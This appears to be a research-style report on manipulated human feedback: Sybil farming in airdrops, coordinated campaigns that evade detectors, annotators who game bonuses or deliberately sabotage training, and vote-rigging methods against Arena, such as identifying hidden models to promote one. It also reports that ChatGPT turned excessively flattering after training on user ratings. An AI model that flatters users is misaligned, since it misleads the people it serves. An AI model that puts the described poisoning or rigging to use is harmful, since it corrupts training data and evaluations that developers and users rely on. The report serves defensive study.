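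Farmers had reported up to 100,000 of their own addresses by 13 May, four days before the deadline, according to a post by LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, quoted by ForkLog. Qureshi's *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* reports that LayerZero then published a preliminary list of 800,000 potential Sybil addresses, about 13% of the total. If the list was roughly right, most farmers had judged their risk to be below the threshold or had not made the calculation.

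### False accusations and appeals

LayerZero's first analysis had flagged more than 2 million addresses. The company then narrowed its criteria to avoid accusing legitimate users, which cut the list by more than half. The totals alone don't show how many of the more than a million removed addresses were Sybils. LayerZero called the shorter list preliminary too and said it might remove addresses as its methods improved.

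If 5 million of the 6 million wallets were honest, a detector that wrongly flagged even 1% of the honest ones would exclude 50,000. Some users objected that the line between ordinary trading and farming was unclear. Haig quotes LayerZero's advice: "If you think you are a sybil, you are most likely a sybil." An honest user who expected a false accusation had the same reason to confess as a farmer, so researchers can't treat every confession as a reliable label.

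Paying informers creates a different problem, because they lose little by filing a false report unless the project penalises it. LayerZero required each report to cover at least 20 addresses and explain its method, and paid only the first person to report an address. The scheme's repository, *sybil report*, also barred claims on addresses that LayerZero and its partners had already listed. Still, so many reports arrived that LayerZero paused the scheme within days, ForkLog reported. Pellegrino suggested that informers pay a deposit. If the deposit were twice the reward and informers lost it for a wrong report, they would expect to profit only if they thought they would be right more than two-thirds of the time.

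Kaczyński and Wiącek describe how farmers can also frame strangers by sending tiny payments to their wallets, which draws those wallets into a suspicious group. A farmer might do this to confuse the detector or to get honest users excluded. The incentive to exclude others is strongest when a project divides a fixed pool of tokens, since every excluded wallet leaves more for the rest.

An accused user can prove that they control a wallet by signing a message with it, but they cannot prove that they do not control the wallets next to it. An appeal has a better chance if the project states its reasons, because the user can then explain, for example, that a payment came from a relative or an exchange. Kaczyński and Wiącek regard the unpredictability of a neural network as useful against farmers, but acknowledge that a project using one may be unable to explain why the model marked an address.

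### From wallets to posts and annotators

No public ledger records who pays for posts on X or which annotators share a bank account. Platforms can look for rough equivalents of the signs Arbitrum used, but few of those signs are visible to an outsider who collects the posts.

| On a blockchain | For posts and annotation accounts | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same first funder | Same device or internet address | The platform | A family, office or university shares a connection |
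| Same final collector | Same payout account | A platform that pays users | Relatives share a bank account |
| Transfers at similar times | Posts or tasks at similar times | Anyone with the timestamps | Strangers react to the same news |
| Similar sequence of actions | Similar text or answers | Anyone with the content | Strangers quote the same source |

Payout accounts are probably the best of these signs in annotation work, since a farmer has to collect the money. They help little with promotional posts, because the sponsor usually pays outside the platform. Devices are easier to disguise. The vendors in the Cambridge study also route traffic through mobile networks to hide its origin. A platform can instead check identities directly, which a later section covers.

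To tell whether one actor is behind several accounts, a developer who trains on crawled web pages usually has only the text, the account names and perhaps the times of posting. Comparison preferences contain even less, because an annotator who chooses between two answers may write nothing. The best sign of a common actor in the choices themselves is shared mistakes. Two annotators who both choose the better answer may just be competent, but two accounts with the same unusual errors on many tasks probably have something in common, which could be an owner or only a misunderstanding of the same instruction.

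*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) stresses that even when crowds really do act alike, there may be no manipulation. That distinction matters less when building a training dataset than when deciding whether to ban accounts, because honest volunteers who share a script are still not independent sources.

### How language models defeat timing and text checks

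People who needed fifty versions of a message used to copy text to save time, but with an LLM they no longer need to. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured the effect by adding artificial campaigns to real data from the messaging service Telegram, so that the researchers knew exactly which accounts belonged to a campaign. The real data came from 195 public channels, and about a fifth of their messages concerned the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. For each channel, an LLM wrote ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus up to four posts that spread an invented story.

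They then ran five detectors. Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| The detector looks for | Easier campaign | Score | Harder campaign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Close timing | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
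| The same link | Posts share a link | 1.00 | Posts have no link | About chance |
| Similar wording | Reworded story with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Reworded vague rumour | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator can reword posts, delay them or leave out links with almost no effort, and each change completely defeats one of the first three detectors. Those detectors would still catch careless operators, such as one who posts near-identical text seconds apart, as X alleges in its London lawsuit. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that real coordinated accounts already adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities.

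Comparing meaning works much better. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used software that turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts that have similar meanings, even in different languages. It found every campaign that posted four times a day, including those that mixed Russian and English. Its scores for quiet campaigns also look high, but the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious included, on average, at most one from the campaign. This happened because real channels greatly outnumbered campaign channels, and some of them resembled each other more than the campaign channels did.

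An investigator who lowered the threshold enough to catch 80% of the hardest quiet campaign would also flag 16.6% of the real channels, or roughly 32 real channels for every 8 correct detections. The detector wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect and pass on open-source intelligence, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. The groups were small, so these rates are uncertain, but channels that relay the same sources were clearly more likely to be wrongly flagged. A developer who deleted everything above such a threshold could remove some political viewpoints far more than others.

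The detectors did even worse when an LLM also wrote the ordinary posts. In a simulated Telegram where one model wrote the posts for all the independent channels, the detector that compared posts by meaning scored only 0.57 to 0.61. By that detector's measure, a typical simulated channel was about 40 times as similar to other channels as a typical real one was. The campaign channels also posted more ordinary material than in the first test, which made them harder to detect. The simulation exaggerates the problem because real users don't all rely on one model, but it suggests that campaigns will become harder to spot as honest people also write with LLMs.

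Style can still reveal that an LLM wrote a text. A simple classifier distinguished the simulated posts from real ones with a score of 0.96. Such a classifier would help against a campaign only while people write most of the honest posts around it, and it would show that a model wrote the text, not that several accounts have one owner.

Other researchers combine text with records of what accounts do. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a system that finds fake reviews by examining both their language and the network of accounts and products around them. StarScout, the software that searched for fake GitHub stars, uses no text and looks for accounts that keep starring the same projects at about the same time. Rewording does not affect this pattern, but an operator can weaken it by spreading the accounts over more targets and longer periods. The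 operator would then need more accounts for the same effect.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks make bot detectors look better than they are because they compare bots with randomly chosen users, most of whom post little. A harder test would compare bots with honest people who post as often, and would use later data or data from another platform. The real channels that looked most coordinated in the Telegram experiment were difficult cases of this kind.

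Dataset builders can keep a group of suspiciously similar accounts but give the whole group the weight of one source, an option that token projects and annotation platforms lack. A single actor behind the accounts then gains little from having many. If the grouping is a mistake and the accounts belong to honest people, their words stay in the dataset with less influence, and nobody loses wages or tokens.

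## Annotators who work for the reward

An annotator with one account and a verified name can still supply bad labels. Companies pay for human judgments because they have no cheaper way to get them, which also makes the judgments hard to check. Carelessness therefore often goes unnoticed, but it is only one cause of bad labels, and a remedy for one cause may not address another.

### Four kinds of bad label

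An annotator makes an honest error when they try to pick the better answer and fail. For example, someone without medical training might prefer a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug. A low-effort label comes from an annotator who does not try, such as one who picks the longer answer without reading either.

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion, giving what survey researchers call non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found something similar in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on separate occasions. Preference labelling can produce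 non-attitudes when an annotator has to choose between two equally good greetings.

Finally, an annotator may misreport a judgment to influence the model. A party supporter could always choose the answer that flatters the party, regardless of its quality. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. At other times the contractor was inattentive and chose at random, so one person can supply more than one kind of bad label.

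To help tell the four apart, a company can ask the same question again later or ask one with an obvious answer.

| Kind of label | When the question comes up again | When the answer is obvious |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Usually the same answer | Usually right |
| Low effort | Often a different answer, unless the annotator follows a rule such as "pick the longer one" | Often wrong |
| No real opinion | Often a different answer | Usually right |
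| Deliberate influence | Usually the same answer | Right, unless the question touches the subject the annotator wants to influence |

Neither check separates honest errors from deliberate influence. To tell them apart, a company has to look at whether an annotator's mistakes favour a particular person, product or cause.

### Effort that the company cannot see

Economists use the principal-agent model to study jobs in which an employer (the principal) cannot observe how hard a worker (the agent) tries. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, apply it to annotation:

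1. The company offers base pay, plus a bonus for passing a test.
2. The annotator chooses an effort level θ. In the simplest version, θ is the share of questions that the annotator judges properly, and the annotator guesses on the rest.
3. The company looks at n of the answers, estimates θ from them, and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

In this model, the annotator chooses the effort that best balances expected pay against the trouble of working. With base pay alone, the best choice is to do as little as possible.

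The company can use golden questions for the test. These are tasks with known answers, hidden among the ordinary ones. Suppose it uses 20 and requires 16 correct answers to pass. The table shows how often different annotators pass this test, and how often they pass one with 200 questions and the same 80% pass mark.

| Annotator | Share of answers right | Passes with 20 questions | Passes with 200 questions |
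|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| Judges half the questions, guesses the rest | 75% | 41% | 6% |
| Judges 70% | 85% | 83% | 98% |
| Judges 80% | 90% | 96% | Almost always |
| Copies a model that is right 95% of the time | 95% | 99.7% | Almost always |

The 20-question test excludes random clickers but lets through many people who do half the work. Annotators who copy a model's answers are the most likely to earn the bonus, although they contribute no human judgment. Adding golden questions does not help against copying, which a later section covers.

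If annotators' effort is fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially with the number of test questions, so a longer test helps against people who do half the work. But annotators who know about the test can adjust their effort. With 20 questions, raising accuracy from 85% to 90% increases the chance of a bonus by 13 percentage points. With 200 questions, the increase is only 2 points, so annotators have less reason to make the extra effort. To restore that incentive, the company has to move the pass mark closer to the accuracy it wants, and some annotators who work exactly as hard as it wants will then fail through bad luck.

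Liu and colleagues calculate how often this happens. Suppose each golden question yields a score that varies around θ with a standard deviation of 1, and the annotator passes if the average score reaches τ. A small increase in effort then raises expected pay, per unit of effort, by

W √(n / 2π) e^(−n(θ − τ)² / 2)

where W is the bonus. The annotator stops adding effort when this gain equals the cost of the extra work. That cost does not depend on n, so as n grows, the exponential term has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n to offset the growing √n in front of it. This happens when θ is about √(log n) standard errors above the pass mark. The chance that bad luck pulls the average score down that far is roughly proportional to

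1 / √(n log n)

Going from 25 to 100 golden questions therefore cuts undeserved failures by only a little more than half, for example from 10% to about 4%. If effort were fixed, error would fall exponentially, and the same increase would cut a 10% error to about 0.01%.

Undeserved failures cost the company money because most people dislike risk and want higher pay if they might lose a bonus they have earned. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks at the same slow rate. If annotators cared only about their average pay, a single golden question would be enough. Liu and colleagues also consider paying in proportion to the score instead of using a pass mark. The loss then shrinks faster, at the rate 1/n, but the company has less control over how much effort annotators choose.

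### Choosing golden questions

Liu and colleagues use their model to derive two criteria for golden questions. The answer should be nearly certain, because if careful people split evenly on a question, a "wrong" choice is no evidence of low effort. The question should also resemble the ordinary ones, because annotators who can recognise golden questions need to work only on those.

To find suitable questions, they run all the answer pairs through a reward model and keep the ones it is most certain about. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. Experts can then check the selection by hand. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, since earlier research showed that annotators can attack a test that has too few.

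Pairs that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too, so this method tends to select questions that an annotator who copies a chatbot's answers will get right. This problem matters more as chatbots improve.

Liu and colleagues tested the second criterion on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Ninety people each chose the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. These looked like the other seven for half of the participants, but for the other half they contained an instruction to select a particular response, as attention checks in surveys do. Everyone who answered both golden questions correctly earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

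| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven, both golden answers right | Accuracy on the other seven, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions were better at identifying careful annotators, but the evidence is weak. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, less than a third of one question per person, and each half had only 45 people. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary-looking questions may also make annotators more careful. The experiment cannot show whether a bonus makes them more careful, because both halves had the same bonus.

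Whether golden questions are appropriate also depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have. They suit annotators who are supposed to copy the designers' judgments, but they will distort a sample of the public, whose disagreements are part of what the developer wants to measure.

### Inconsistent annotators

A company can check whether annotators agree with themselves, which avoids penalising unusual opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PRISM and with the dataset from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The same person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

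Inconsistent ratings don't always mean that an annotator has no opinion. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as "constructed preferences", opinions that people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They may have found the answer balanced the first time and evasive the second. Such ratings contain some information about what the person values, unlike the ratings of "Hello", which contain almost none.

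Inconsistency can also change which prompts a dataset marks as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues split the *PluriHarms* annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, drew groups of five, and called a prompt harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgment for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix shows that, compared with groups drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed when the groups came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine these two counts, in which case removing the less consistent half flipped only about 11%.

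The filter may have removed people with a more permissive view of harm. The less consistent half rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Random errors should not push ratings in one direction like this, unless the scale leaves more room on one side.

The way Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency makes this more likely. They sorted prompts into themes and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of prompts that person had rated. By this measure, someone who rates every prompt about drugs 90 and every prompt about insults 20 looks more consistent than someone who gives 10 to a medical question about drugs and 95 to a request for help making them, although the second person has probably read the prompts more closely.

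Age, income, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter probably did not remove one demographic group. It could still have removed people who share an unusual view of harm but not an age or income. *PluriHarms* found that predictions tailored to individual annotators were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus, which suggests that many differences between people are real. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

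Repeating identical questions is a fairer test, because someone with a rare but settled opinion passes it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They say a reliable estimate takes 15 to 20 repeats per person. At a 5% repeat rate, an annotator would have to answer 300 to 400 questions, and many short-term workers may leave before then.

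### Misreporting to steer the model

An annotator who cares how the model behaves may give consistent answers that are all exaggerated. Suppose five annotators want a chatbot's formality set at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average, 5. If the annotator who wants 8 claims to want 10, the average rises to 5.4, which is closer to what that annotator wants. If the developer uses the median (the middle value) instead, the setting stays at 5 despite the lie.

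In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the general problem of annotators who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. They call a training method strategyproof if no annotator can gain this way, whatever the other annotators do. Two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. They prove that, under one of these methods, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case make the resulting model almost worthless to the group as a whole. In their example, the annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

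Complete protection can also greatly reduce annotators' satisfaction with the model. With k annotators, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best model would provide, or 1% for 100 annotators. The proof treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting theorem which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same annotator or always choose between the same two options. That annotator may want what everyone else dislikes, and both options may be bad.

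Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median for every feature of an answer, as in the formality example. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then picks the model that does best under the least favourable median consistent with the data. The most an annotator can gain by lying scales with √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per annotator, so collecting four times as many comparisons halves the possible gain.

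This guarantee holds only if the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. That is rarely possible with real answers, since a shorter answer usually contains less detail. The method also needs a lot of data from each person. One term in the upper bound on the model's shortfall grows as k√(d/n), so if the developer doubles the number of annotators, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

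A median also protects the developer only if each account belongs to a different person. In the formality example, the annotator who wants 8 could open three more accounts and report 10 from all four. The median of the eight reports would then be 8.

Under the theory, annotators are truthful when they report what they want from the model, even if that is harmful. Cox's saboteur, who wanted worse models and chose worse answers, would count as truthful. Using a median limits the damage such a person can do but gives them no reason to stop.

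### Spam and rented accounts

Reports from labelling companies mostly describe people who want more money for less work, and few who want to steer a model. One of the largest cases involved Scale AI, a labelling company in which Meta bought a 49% stake for $14 billion in 2025. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about a Scale programme that was supposed to provide experts to train Google's AI. According to Landymore's summary of the documents in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and AI-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, that nobody checked for the required degrees, and that some spammers Scale had caught returned through a VPN, which hides a user's location.

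A Scale spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received the data. The documents are good evidence that spam entered the programme, but they do not show how much of it reached Google's models.

Attempts to stop cheating can also harm honest workers. Scale told staff in memos to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* relays a Business Insider report on spreadsheets that Scale had left public. Some spreadsheets marked workers as "cheating", and others listed contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned".

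In September 2026, Cox reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI to do their tasks. Internal instructions told reviewers not to use AI detectors, calling them unreliable, and to judge "the overall pattern" of someone's work instead. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. The instructions also forbade them to tell suspected contractors what had raised suspicion, because that would make AI use easier to hide. As with airdrops, this secrecy makes it harder for honest people to appeal. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have used one.

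Other people work through somebody else's account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* explains that Outlier, a platform owned by Scale, sets pay according to local rates, so a worker in Kenya can earn much more through a Canadian account. The worker does the tasks, the account's owner collects the money, and they split it. To appear to be in the account's country, workers use residential proxies, which route their traffic through a home internet connection there.

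When AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings, six people in Kenya responded. One said that a Canadian owner already gave him 50%. Another said that he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Such claims are hard to verify, and some people in this market are fraudsters. The reporters paid one seller $100 for an account and never received it.

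*AI training is booming* cites a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider reported them. The large labelling companies prohibit account sales and say they have safeguards. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It did not directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones doing the work.

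Labels from a rented account fail the source condition even when the renter's work is careful and sincere, because the dataset may record a Kenyan's judgments as a Canadian's. If one manager's team works through dozens of accounts, the labels may also be less independent than they look.

### Pay and working conditions

Low pay and poor conditions can make cheating more attractive. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by Communications Workers of America on data workers in the United States, describes low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. Unclear metrics undermine the bonus in the principal-agent model, because an annotator who doesn't know what the company measures can't tell whether extra effort will earn it. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* describes an investigation by the news organisation Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly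 qualified "AI tutors" had sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages.

None of these reports measures how pay affects the quality of labels, but an example shows how strong the temptation to rush can be. Suppose a company pays $1 per comparison and a careful judgment takes four minutes. A careful annotator earns $15 an hour, while one who clicks an answer every 30 seconds earns $120. A bonus of half the base pay, as in the Prolific experiment, would raise the careful annotator's pay to only $22.50 an hour. The company would have to rely mainly on the threat of dismissal, which does little to deter someone who has had no tasks for months or can rent another account.

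## Public votes on chatbot answers

Most voters on public comparison sites are unpaid, so they have no bonus to gain by cheating. But almost anyone can vote, and the rankings are worth a lot of money to the companies whose chatbots are ranked.

### How Arena ranks models

The best-known site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. The site picks two models at random to answer each visitor's prompt and reveals their names after the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Arena (2026) reports that the site had collected more than 82 million votes by mid-2026.

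Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes and scales the scores so that a gap of 1 becomes about 174 points, as in chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead would win 64% of the time. The gaps between the top models are much smaller. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the three leading text models on 24 November, all from Google, at 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523 points. The first would beat the second in only 51.6% of comparisons, so a slight change in the scores could reverse their order.

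Arena lists a model once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that people voting in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to its scoring formula to correct for each bias. This works for habits that many voters share, but Arena can't correct for a coordinated voting campaign it hasn't noticed.

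### What a high rank is worth

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena ranks when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena also sells developers detailed analyses based on its users' judgments. Eight months after it started charging for them, sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million, although customers pay per use and can stop at any time.

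People outside the AI industry can also profit from the ranking. The betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi take bets on which company or model will lead Arena's text ranking at a set time. According to DeFi Rate, Polymarket's contract for December 2025 drew $36.3 million in trading, and its contract for October 2026 drew $4.2 million. Each contract depends on a single check of the ranking, so a bettor who manipulated the ranking would need the effect to last only until that check.

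### From votes to training data

When Arena tests an unreleased model, it gives the developer conversation data to help improve it. An older version of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, let the developer receive up to 20% of the votes from such a test. Arena also publishes some of its data, which researchers use to train reward models. Votes cast to promote a model can therefore become preference data. These votes mark the model's answers as better regardless of what the answers say, so a reward model trained on them could learn to favour that model's style.

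Training on Arena data can greatly improve results on similar tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data outperformed its baseline by 112% on ArenaHard. ArenaHard is an automatic benchmark that its makers checked against Arena's ranking, so the gain may reflect an ability to please Arena's voters more than general ability. The same study found that Google and OpenAI together received over 39% of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%.

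In 2025, Meta appealed to voters' tastes without fake votes by entering an experimental version of Llama 4 in Arena. This version gave expressive answers full of emojis and reached second place. The public version lacked this style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena now requires developers who enter a model before its release to confirm that they intend to release the identical model, and removes it from the ranking if they release a different one.

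### Identifying a hidden model

Arena hides the models' names so that voters can't simply support a favourite. To test how well this works, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to recognise each model by the words it used (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*). With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time.

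The researchers then simulated an attacker on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted only when the classifier recognised the target model. About a thousand votes were enough to change the order, but the attacker had to submit many more prompts because the target seldom appeared.

| Model and change in rank | Votes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
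| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| Llama 13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Models near the bottom were easier to move, mostly because they started with fewer votes. New models also have few votes, and Arena shows them more often to collect enough. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, by Zhao, Rush and Goyal, reports this pattern in a small test on the live site in October 2024, when a fifth of the answers came from a family of models that its developer released two days later.

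### Why votes on other models count

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can also change the target model's rank by voting on matchups between two other models, because the formula estimates all scores together.

In an example with four models, T has faced only B and won 60% of the time, and R has faced only C and also won 60% of the time. B and C have met 100 times and won 50 each. T and R have never met, but the formula compares them through B and C and gives them equal scores. If someone then adds ten votes for B over C, B has won 60 of their 110 comparisons, and its score rises above C's by ln(60/50) = 0.18, or 32 points on Arena's scale. Because T's score depends on B's and R's depends on C's, T also moves 32 points ahead of R, although neither was in the new comparisons.

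On the real site, each model has faced many opponents, so one vote has a much smaller effect. The model an attacker wants to promote appears in only about 1% of comparisons, but the attacker can use all of them. In Min and colleagues' simulation with 20,000 manipulated votes, attackers who voted only on the target model's comparisons raised it by about four places on average, and those who used every comparison raised it by about ten. Using every comparison still raised the target by five or six places when it never appeared in any of them. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, but the ten-place gain took all 20,000.

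These simulations used fewer votes than Arena has now. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes in the ranking. In its dataset of about 100,000 votes, many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same share would be about 100,000. Arena's coding and search rankings are closer in size to the test dataset, which makes them easier to manipulate.

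### Careless votes and selective prompts

Careless voting can also change ranks. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the 55,000 votes in a dataset with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. One rose five places, one fell five and one didn't move. Random votes favour no model on average, but these models had few votes and close rivals, so chance was enough to move two of them.

Disagreement with other voters is weak evidence that a voter was careless. Zhao and colleagues gave four motivated computer science students clear criteria and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, and the students still agreed very little. A filter that removed unusual votes would also remove many sincere ones.

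Even sincere votes can distort the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues simulated supporters of a model who submit only prompts that it handles well and then vote for whichever answer is better. Adding comparisons in Hungarian, for example, raised the model Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place. Supporters would not need to identify which model wrote an answer, and checking their votes individually would reveal nothing wrong. But together, their prompts would make Hungarian seem far more common among users' needs than it is. Arena could reduce the effect by grouping similar prompts and limiting the weight of each group.

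### What the defences cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot detection, limits on the rate of voting and checks for suspicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot test, Google's reCAPTCHA. To compare such measures, the researchers wrote the attacker's cost as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c(account) + N × c(action) + c(classifier)

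where N is the number of prompts or votes, m is the number the site allows per account, and ⌈N/m⌉ is the number of accounts needed, rounded up. Without defences, the only real expense is the classifier, about $440.

Logins and per-account limits raise an attacker's costs, but perhaps not by much. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up one place took 18,000 prompts, which would require 180 accounts at a limit of 100 prompts each. If each account needed a ten-cent phone code, like those for X accounts, the codes would cost $18. A rule against reusing prompts could add far more if the attacker had to train a classifier for each new prompt. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2.20 per prompt, or almost $40,000 for the same one-place gain. An attacker might avoid most of that expense, however, because Min and colleagues' classifiers also worked on prompts they had not trained on. On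 the live site, they recognised 161 of 180 answers to such prompts from three models.

Arena can also look for accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking otherwise. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who votes according to them stands out. Larger alterations make such accounts easier to detect but make the published ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning. This cut the attacker's gain from nine or ten places to six or seven, but it also removed honest votes for unexpected winners.

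In a test, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated prompts to the live site and got past both Cloudflare's bot detection and reCAPTCHA. They cast only tie votes to avoid contaminating the data.

There is little public evidence of real attacks. Chatbot Arena said in a statement included in Huang and colleagues' study that, as of early 2025, it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is only weak reassurance, because a successful attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter. One anonymous forum user claimed to have manipulated the ranking and won money betting on it. The platform disputed this, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

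### Ratings inside chatbots

Developers also collect ratings through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their own chatbots. Someone trying to influence a model this way does not have to guess which model wrote an answer. But no public ranking shows whether the ratings had any effect, and the developer can see each account's history and limit its influence.

User ratings can change a model even when nobody coordinates them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later wrote that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

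The attack in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment described earlier needed only one rater. A commercial developer may filter or combine ratings in ways that make this harder, but a small group could still have a large influence on a narrow subject. Suppose users rate 2,000 answers a month about a small company, and 60% of the ratings are positive. Forty people who each add ten negative ratings would lower that share to 50%. If the chatbot receives a million ratings a month in total, these 400 would make up only 0.04% of them and barely change the overall approval rate.

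### Yupp and paid comparisons

Yupp, a start-up that opened to the public in 2025, paid people to compare chatbot answers. Users typed a prompt, saw answers from two or more models and chose the best one. They earned credits, which they could spend on more chats or cash out through PayPal, Stripe or stablecoins (crypto tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar), according to YesPress. Failory's *Paid to use AI* reports that Yupp planned to sell the preference data to AI developers. Yupp had 1.3 million registered users and collected millions of preferences a month, according to Guavy's *Yupp.ai Shutdown Highlights Rapid Evolution of AI Landscape*. Because every account could earn cash, some people may have opened several, so the number of people may be well below the number of registered users.

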